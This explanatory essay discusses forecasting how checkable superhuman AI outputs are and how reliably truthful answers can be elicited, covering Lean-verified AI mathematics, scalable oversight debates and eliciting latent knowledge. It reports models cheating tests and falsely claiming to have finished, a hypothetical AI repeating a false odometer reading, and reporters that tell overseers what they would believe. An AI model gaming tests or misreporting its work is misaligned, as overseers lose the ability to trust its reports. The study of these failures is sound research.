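# Forecasting whether AI outputs beyond human ability can be verified and reliably elicited

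## What is to be forecast, and why it matters

Language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now produce some work that no person could have produced, and some that no person can check by reading it. Anyone deciding whether to use such work needs to know how much effort it takes to check and how often the check is wrong. They also need to know whether a model that could give a correct and truthful answer will do so when asked. The answers change from one generation of models to the next, and developers often have to commit to decisions before they can measure either, so they need forecasts.

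### How models learn from judgments and from checks

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces answers and each answer receives a score called a reward. The training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the source of the reward matters a great deal.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgments. Raters compare answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can then score far more answers than the raters could read, but its scores measure approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the method as still necessary for tasks that are subjective or whose right answer depends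 on context.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a program does the scoring. It runs code against a set of tests, or it compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, which the tester knows independently of the model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe one widely used procedure. The program samples a group of answers to the same question, gives each a reward *r*, and computes

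advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, without a person having to read any of them.

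Automatic checks make mistakes too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a program that compares answers with the ground truth may reject a correct one because of its format. Accepting a wrong answer is the more serious error here. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes *r\**(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if answer *y* to problem *x* is actually correct, from *V*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if the answer passes the available checks. Training uses only *V*. Code that fails a sound test is wrong, but code that passes may still contain errors that nobody tested for.

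### Why human judgment weakens as tasks get harder

As AI progresses, it can tackle harder tasks, but people's ability to reliably evaluate hard tasks does not improve with it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023), who then led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems behave as people intend), drew these two abilities as lines on a graph. He expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to start failing around the point where the lines cross. Past that point, raters can still score outputs, and training still moves the model towards whatever scores well.

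Training on raters' approval removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) conclude that the remaining errors will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They add that models make kinds of mistakes that people rarely make and that reviewers therefore do not look for. One of their examples is an AI agent that builds a test for deceptive behaviour and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

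They worry most about tasks without clear success criteria on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about a more capable one. Proving a theorem is also hard, but experts reliably agree on whether a proof works.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code is growing and reviewers are leaving fewer comments per line. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing, but the trend fits what people inside the laboratories report. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

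### The two quantities

The first quantity to forecast is **the resources needed to check outputs on tasks that people cannot perform, and the error rate of those checks**. The resources are expert hours, money and computing. The error rate has two parts: the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts and the share of right outputs that it rejects.

Work beyond human ability can be easy to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, too many for anyone to read, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the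 statement and the proof after running several independent checking programs. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the machine checks and found no error, but his 265-page draft guide for human readers still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

Six weeks earlier OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, and in that case checking took longer than producing. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, whereas expert review of a major result typically takes months or years. Only around 45% of the papers came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked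 in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. So even within mathematics, the effort needed to check two similarly ambitious outputs can differ enormously depending on the form in which they arrive.

The second quantity is **the reliability of elicitation on those same tasks**. Elicitation means getting a model to give the best or most truthful answer it can, and its reliability is roughly how often a given method succeeds. Current models do not always give such answers. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could count those false claims because they knew that no solution existed, but nobody knows this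 about a task that is merely very hard.

An AI's answer can be easy to elicit but hard to verify, or the reverse. Suppose a family photographs two thousand pages of a grandfather's letters, in a language none of them reads, and gives the pictures to an AI assistant. They ask whether he ever mentions a brother. The model processes every page and truthfully reports finding no mention of one, but to confirm this the family would have to pay a translator to read all the letters. Then they ask for the combination of his safe, which he wrote down in one of the letters. They can check any answer in ten seconds by trying it on the safe. The first two numbers the model offers, a birthday and a house number, don't work, and the right one appears only after somebody tells the assistant to list every number on every page. The model was able to find the combination from the start, but the earlier requests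 did not elicit it.

A little arithmetic puts the quantities back together. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are right, which depends both on what the model can do and on how well the elicitation method works. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that a check accepts, and *b* the share of right answers that it rejects. Among the answers that pass, the share that is right equals

*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

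If *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.05 (values invented for illustration), about 96% of the accepted answers are right. If the model does worse and *p* falls to 0.2, the same check yields only 70%. If *p* stays at 0.7 but the wrong answers become more persuasive, raising *a* to 0.5, the figure is 82%. With no check, every answer is accepted, so *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and the share of accepted answers that are right is just *p*, which depends entirely on the model and how the user asks.

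### Decisions that depend on the forecast

A developer who expects checks to be easy and accurate can give work to AI systems and inspect the results. If checking will probably stay laborious, the developer may still act on unchecked answers, provided elicitation is good enough to raise the probability of a correct answer above the reliance threshold, the point at which acting is worth the risk. If neither condition holds, the sensible choice is to have humans do the task or leave it undone.

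The most important case is delegating AI safety research to AI. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, one generation of AI agents helps to study whether the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. In most sciences later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here an overconfident assessment could lead the developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The developer therefore has to judge beforehand how far to trust the research.

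A body of research can be hard to judge even when each paper seems sound on its own. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the 20% comes entirely from one assumption that all ten share, the chance is one in five. A reviewer who checked every paper competently but missed the shared assumption could be far too confident that the model is safe.

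Leike was more hopeful about delegation. He argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. For example, finding a bug in a large program is hard, but once an assistant has pointed to the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, a person can confirm it fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues reply that if safety research is broken into pieces, some of them will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. The disagreement is about whether a person can recognise a flaw once it has been pointed out. People usually can in code, but it is much less clear that they can when the question is how far a result on a small model carries over to a large one. A person can also confirm only the flaws that an assistant actually finds.

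Developers already face a milder version of the choice. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that a person supervises and approves the output but need not understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that staff explain selected pieces of work to independent auditors without AI help, and that developers stop work on any piece the staff cannot explain. How much delay such a rule is worth depends on how good other checks will be in a year or two.

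Outside the laboratories, people have to decide which AI results to publish and build on. In autumn 2026, a committee of five physicists reviewed OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that a computer settled whether the formal proof was valid, but that it was harder to decide whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. The theorem was at first slightly too weak, and the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the result is still of a kind that the official problem statement expressly excludes. The committee had held back the material while it checked, and after complaints it released the rest on 25 November, marked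 as unassessed.

### Probability forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, such as a 70% chance that an error rate will exceed 10% in a specified test. The forecast question needs a deadline and criteria for deciding the outcome. Applying those criteria is called resolution.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In its common form it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For one forecaster at 80% and another at 60%:

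- If the event happens, they score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
- If it does not, they score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

A permanent answer of 50% earns 0.25 every time. One question says little about skill, so analysts average the score over many.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *f*, their expected score is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *f*, and it is smallest when *f* equals *q*, so stating a higher or lower number makes the expected score worse.

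All of this requires a value for *o*. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI will have retracted more than twenty of its 722 manuscripts by the end of October 2027. Anyone can resolve it by counting retractions, but that count reflects only the errors that people find and act on. If the manuscripts were full of errors that nobody noticed, the question would resolve the same way as if there were none. To score a forecast of how many manuscripts are actually wrong, somebody would have to know how many are.

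Forecasts on such questions come mainly from forecasting platforms and expert panels. A forecasting platform, such as Metaculus, is a website where many people post probabilities on the same question, and the operator combines them and scores them once the question resolves. An expert panel is a group of specialists whom an organiser asks for forecasts and often for their reasons.

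## What it means that people cannot verify an output

Whether anyone can supply the outcome that a scoring rule needs depends much more on how an output can be checked than on whether a person could have produced it. Nobody knows how to find the two prime factors of certain 600-digit numbers, even with the largest computers. If an AI offered a pair, a laptop could multiply them and compare the result in under a second. Conversely, a child can truthfully report what she dreamed last night, which takes no special ability, but nobody can confirm it.

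A claim that people "cannot verify" something is incomplete without details of who is checking, how much they can spend and how long they can wait.

### Grades of checking

The possibilities run from a check that costs almost nothing to no check at all:

- A mechanical check. A program settles the matter, as it does with the two prime numbers.
- A costly expert check. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. Each answer had to be a complete argument in a specialised field, and in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) the company called correctness "hard to establish without expert review".
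- A check that only time supplies. Suppose an AI designs a paint and predicts that it will keep a steel bridge free of rust for thirty years. Engineers can imitate weathering in a laboratory, but they will not know about the bridge until the thirty years are up.
- A check of samples only. An AI translates a court archive of 100,000 pages, and the court can afford to have translators read 300 of them.
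- No check. A patient dies after an operation, and her family asks an AI whether she would have lived without it. Records of similar patients bear on the probability, but nobody can find out what would have happened to her.

Checking a random sample can show that errors are uncommon, but it will probably miss a rare one. If the translators check 300 of 100,000 pages at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the pages contain one, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. That still allows for nearly a thousand faulty pages. If the case depends on a single mistranslated confession, the chance that it is among the 300 pages is 0.3%. The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who reads a small part of a large program in which one line lets an intruder in.

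Some properties of an output are often easier to verify than others. Automatic tests can show whether an accounting program returns the right totals, but an experienced engineer has to judge whether it is secure, and only years of use will show how easily other people can maintain it.

People also invent new checks. A controlled trial can show a health official that a vaccine protects people, even if the official could not have designed the vaccine and does not fully understand how it works. Anyone forecasting how hard AI outputs will be to check in 2030 therefore has to consider both how much harder the outputs will get and which new checks people will have invented by then.

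### Measuring the difficulty

One simple measure is the time it takes to check an output divided by the time it took to produce. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said its model spent about 88 hours developing the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The ratio is about 0.19, excluding the time mathematicians have since spent trying to understand the result.

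The ratio also depends on whose production time one uses. Suppose a referee needs 150 hours to check a proof that a mathematician would have taken 1,500 hours to find. Checking takes a tenth as long as the mathematician's work, but if a model found the proof in three hours, checking takes fifty times as long as the model's work. The comparison with human time helps a buyer decide whether to delegate, while the comparison with model time helps predict whether unchecked work will pile up. TheGAP between checking time and model time widens as models get faster, even if no single output becomes harder to check.

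The rates at which a check accepts wrong outputs and rejects right ones are harder to measure, because someone has to know which outputs are wrong. An experimenter can take 100 sound proofs, plant an error in 50 of them and give all 100 to reviewers. If the reviewers accept five of the flawed proofs, the check accepts 10% of wrong outputs. This method only tests for the kinds of errors that people think to plant.

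Wrongful rejections are easy to overlook. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read an OpenAI paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the OpenAI papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. If any of those papers are correct, a normal editorial process would have rejected a true result because of how it was written.

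Disagreement between experts puts a lower limit on their error rate, even when no one knows the correct answers. Suppose two experts each judge the same 100 outputs right or wrong, and they differ on 20. Exactly one of them is mistaken in each of those 20 cases, so together they have made at least 20 mistakes in 200 judgments. In general, if two experts disagree on a share *d* of outputs, their average error rate is at least *d*/2.

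People can agree that an output is correct and still be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

Two reviewers who list specific errors can estimate how many they have both missed. Say the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first found. If he catches half of all errors, there are about 20 in total. The two have found 16 between them, so they have missed about 4. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are about equally easy to spot. If some are hard for everybody, the true total is higher.

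### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike's claim that evaluating work is generally easier than doing it is one side of an older dispute. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, defended a similar view against the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano's case runs roughly as follows:

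1. In almost every field of research and development, recognising good work is much easier than producing it.
2. Checkers do not have to judge from the finished product alone. They can run it, ask for explanations and tests, and repeat the experiments.
3. Alignment research is enough like those other fields.
4. So people can probably verify useful contributions to it from an AI.

He gives many examples of work that is easier to check than to produce. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains known observations is far easier than inventing the theory, and testing a quantum computer is easier than building one for anyone who can run experiments on it.

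John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, starts from what makes expertise hard to acquire:

1. In most fields, the bulk of the problem is working out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to.
2. A checker who does not know which questions to ask will miss the faults that matter.
3. Learning which questions to ask takes much the same expertise as doing the work.
4. So in those fields checking is not much easier than producing.

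Wentworth adds that this kind of difficulty is hard to describe, so clear examples are rare. If he is right, a list of familiar examples will make checking look easier than it usually is.

One reply to Wentworth is that a person with no hacking skill can still see whether a particular hack works. He answers that whether code works is only one of the things that matter. Another programmer will have to read and change it later, and a non-expert may not think to ask about that. He also points out that a formal check requires an exact specification of what the program should do, and writing one is often about as much work as writing the program.

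Christiano's critics object that his examples come from people who were trying to do good work. Someone who wants to deceive can put the flaw where the checker is least likely to look. Christiano grants that a determined deceiver could build computer hardware that looks useful and isn't, but thinks this would be much harder than building hardware that works. He also thinks recognising a good argument against the fake would be easier than making the fake. Somebody has to find that argument first, though, as with the software bug in Leike's example.

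Some participants appeal to the theory of computation. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to P if a computer can find a solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make checking a solution to those problems easier than finding one. Wentworth replies that most practical problems are not in NP. His example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's own long-term values. Nobody can write a program that tests a proposed choice, because nobody can state those values precisely enough, and more computing power would not help. The theory supports Christiano only where someone can write down what counts as a right answer.

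People often buy expert work that they could not do themselves, which makes it a good test of both arguments. A homeowner who pays an electrician to rewire her house can flip every switch, and if the kitchen stays dark, she knows something is wrong. In ten minutes she has checked work she could not have done in a month, as Christiano would expect. But a loose connection behind the plaster may work normally until it starts a fire, and she would not know to ask about it.

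Most rewired houses are safe all the same. Wentworth's explanation is that buying expertise usually works when the job is standardised and other experts can tell when it is done badly. For wiring, the building code lists questions the homeowner would not have thought of, an inspector knows where to look for loose connections, and an electrician who does shoddy work can lose his licence.

Made-to-order work is harder to buy. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for a simple app to keep track of his customers. He could see that it was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't tell beforehand which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to keep paying for apps until he found a competent one. A critic replied that such a buyer should pay for a result instead of for hours. That works when the buyer can describe the result in advance and recognise it, as a president could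 if he offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon.

Christiano is therefore right about expert work when its faults show up in use, and Wentworth is right when they stay hidden. Buyers cope with hidden faults mainly by relying on inspectors who could do the work themselves. There are no such people for work beyond human ability, so buyers can only see whether it works, run mechanical checks, and use AI inspectors.

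Even if checking an output is always easier than producing it, checking may still take more work than people can do. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 hours to find and 1,000 to check. Checking 372 such proofs would take one person about 200 years of full-time work. A forecast should say how many hours or how much money a check takes, as well as how that compares with producing the output.

### What a Lean proof settles in OpenAI's manuscripts

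OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, on 6 October 2026. In the accompanying announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more.

A Lean file for a theorem contains definitions, a formal statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps, the definitions or the axioms. If the proof passes and relies on no unusual axioms, the formal statement is true as written. The reader does not have to trust the author or follow the argument. The check catches errors in hidden steps, where mathematicians most often go wrong.

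Lean's kernel checks the proof, but not whether the formal statement means what its author says. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) have no negatives, and the standard definition of subtraction gives 0 when a larger number is subtracted from a smaller one. So Lean will accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. The proof is sound, but a reader who didn't know the definition would misunderstand what it proves. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. If it begins "suppose that *x* is smaller than itself", any conclusion follows, because no such *x* exists.

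Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in ordinary language, which is usually far less work than checking the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes a 249-page document in which OpenAI published ten results, each with a formal proof, in August 2026. A reader who trusts the kernel can find out whether the results are true by studying only the ten theorem statements and their definitions. The comparison still takes expertise, as the physicists who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof found.

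The Lean proof can also differ from the written one. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two for Navier–Stokes and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen believes the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the result holds are reading an argument that no computer has checked.

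### The results without Lean proofs

Estimates of how much of the October release has a machine-checked proof depend on what one counts. Xena's 45% was the share of papers with any Lean code. Infobae reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification.

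OpenAI made weaker promises about its October release than about its August one. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, but it called the October manuscripts raw research data. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026), a guide to the theoretical computer science in the collection, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

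OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI's internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Knowing who found it would help a forecaster judge how closely outsiders are reading the papers.

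The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That figure is a poor estimate of the error rate because it excludes errors that nobody has found and may include minor revisions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects that most of the results are right or fixable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that have not been verified in Lean.

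Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. These matter because a check that catches 98% of errors can still let many through when most attempts fail. International Business Times reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model produced a purported solution every time, 300 were right, and OpenAI's checks accepted all of those along with 2% of the 3,700 wrong ones. The company would then have accepted 374 solutions, of which 74, or about one in five, would be wrong.

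Independent checking since October has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Whether he meant one of the thirty or one of the seven, the share is well below the average for the whole release, so the Lean proofs may be unevenly spread across fields. He expects the community to take time to accept the results.

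Some mathematicians are already using results that nobody has checked. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that it had let him avoid several technical complications in his own work. The proof had still not passed review in late November, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's Russian report on the interview, *FT* (2026). If the proof fails, Kim will need another argument for any conclusions that depend on it.

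A later result has confirmed at least one October claim without anyone having to read the October proof. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows from the Riemann hypothesis, under which every zero with positive real part has real part 1/2. So when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the hypothesis found with Claude in November, they also established OpenAI's weaker claim. The model's answer was right, though its argument could still contain a mistake. Such later confirmations are useful evidence about whether to trust a model's unchecked answers, but they cover only the questions that somebody goes on to solve.

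### When the experts already have an answer

Experts make mistakes even in tests with answers written in advance, where checking an output seems easiest. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote to test AI systems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks graded by automatic tests, and found that its answer keys were also unreliable.

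Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong on 10% of problems, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%. A weaker model that repeats all the key's errors and gets another 10% of problems wrong also scores 90%. To tell the two models apart, someone has to work out whether the model or the key is right wherever they disagree, and few people are qualified to do that for the hardest problems.

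Open-ended research has no answer key, so the closest substitute is the judgment of someone who has already studied the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

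These judges had worked through the question themselves, so they were better able than most to spot a weak result. They may also have been too quick to reject an approach that differed from their own, but two cases are too few to tell how often that happens.

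## What elicitation is, and when it is reliable enough

When people cannot check a model's answer, whether they should act on it depends largely on how they elicited it. **Capability elicitation** means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, while **knowledge elicitation** means getting it to report what it represents as true, whether or not a person could check the report.

Getting an AI to do its best work does not guarantee that it will tell people what it knows, or vice versa. Suppose a car dealer gives an AI a car's service records, which show that somebody wound back the odometer, and asks it to write an advert. The AI writes the best advert it can, and the car sells within an hour. But when the buyer asks about the mileage, the AI repeats the odometer reading, even though it knows the reading is false. It could instead have told the buyer about the odometer but written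 a dull advert, because the dealer forgot to tell it that most of his customers were taxi drivers.

Capability elicitation is usually easier to judge than knowledge elicitation. If a model solves a problem, that shows it can. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt might have worked or the model might have held back deliberately. With knowledge elicitation, even a success can be impossible to recognise, because a statement like "The car has done 40,000 miles" reads the same whether or not it matches what the model has worked out.

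A model can represent the correct answer internally while outputting a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. The probe could usually recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. The researchers could confirm this because they knew the correct answers.

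### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains what makes knowledge elicitation hard when nobody knows the correct answers. The problem is still known by that name, usually shortened to ELK.

They imagine a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, which is too complicated for its owner to operate. An AI system protects the diamond as follows:

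1. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People rate the predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the system carries out the one with the highest-rated footage.

Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage looks the same, so people rate both highly. But to predict the footage correctly, the model had to infer that the picture would be there. Its computation therefore contains information that would change people's ratings, and the ELK problem is to train the model to report it.

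The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough system might find a way around any number of cameras. The owner would also be in an arms race with the system that is supposed to protect the diamond.

Instead, they add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then hope that it will also answer truthfully in situations they do not understand.

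### Two reporters with the same score

This kind of training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* uses the predictor's computation to determine what happened to the diamond and reports it in human terms. The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

| Situation | What a person would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
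|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | In the room | Gone | In the room |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last situation, which people cannot label correctly. Let *z*(*x*) be what is true in situation *x* and *h*(*x*) be what a person would believe. If the predictor is right about the situation, the direct translator outputs *z*(*x*), while the human simulator outputs *h*(*x*). Training rewards reporters for matching the human label, *h*(*x*). In the situations that people chose because they were sure of the answer, *h* and *z* are equal, so both reporters earn the same score, no matter how many labels of this kind are added.

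Mistakes in the labels also give the human simulator a higher score than the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and get 100 wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those 100 labels and is penalized for each, while the human simulator repeats the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the human simulator. People can't find out by asking the model. As *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, a model that gives the answer people are most likely to believe will say yes when asked whether it is being honest.

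### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation in which it would fail. They play several rounds:

- The builder asks a person to tamper with the vault in a way that would fool other people, and then to label the result. Say the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the person exploits number 9, which an observer would not think to check. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies that training could produce a simulation of a more careful observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter would still miss tampering based on physics that no human knows.
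- The builder uses AI assistants to teach people more physics. The breaker replies that training a predictor may be a far cheaper way to gain knowledge than research that people can follow, so human understanding could still fall behind.
- The builder penalises complicated reporters. A direct translator only has to locate human concepts in the predictor's computation, while a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker imagines a predictor that represents the world as atoms or fields. Translating from that into "the diamond is in the room" might take more machinery than simulating a person.

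In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes, and paid out $274,000 including honourable mentions. Each winning proposal overcame all the counterexamples published by then, and the Center went on to describe new counterexamples.

One prizewinning idea is to penalise reporters during training if their answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and nobody watching can see it. The human simulator would answer that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. But the penalty could also fall on honest reporters. A predictor might store its picture of the world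 as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small change that completely alters the situation it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump as well.

Christiano and his coauthors on the original report differed about the prospects. He gave about a 50% chance that the hardest version of the problem can be solved, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, a later reviewer wrote that as far as he knew the problem was still open.

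### The worst case and the average case

The Center's version of ELK is a worst-case problem. A method has to produce honest answers however training shapes the predictor, so a single coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, defeats it. The average-case problem is to find out how often a method gets truthful answers from the models developers actually train, on the questions people ask. A method could fail in the worst case and still get truthful answers often enough to be useful.

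*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for assuming the worst, two of which matter here. The training procedure is not adversarial, so the chance of getting an honest reporter depends on how common honest ones are among those it might produce. If half are honest, the chance is about 50%. But if something is searching for a way past the safeguards, a single gap may be enough.

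The vault involves both. Suppose a reporter correctly identifies 9,999 out of 10,000 randomly chosen plans that lose the diamond. If the search procedure examines 100,000 such plans, the reporter will miss about ten, and the system will carry one out if its footage rates higher than that of the plans that protect the diamond. Accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a reporter will be when its answers help decide which plans survive a search.

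Optimists about the average case have two main replies. One is that honest reporting may simply be what training tends to find, because the predictor already models the situation. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is plausible at first sight. In experiments reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues did about as well without labels as with human labels on three tasks, but people could label all three. The other reply is that developers can stick to weaker systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, and use them to find a better solution. That depends on developers holding off on more capable systems in the meantime.

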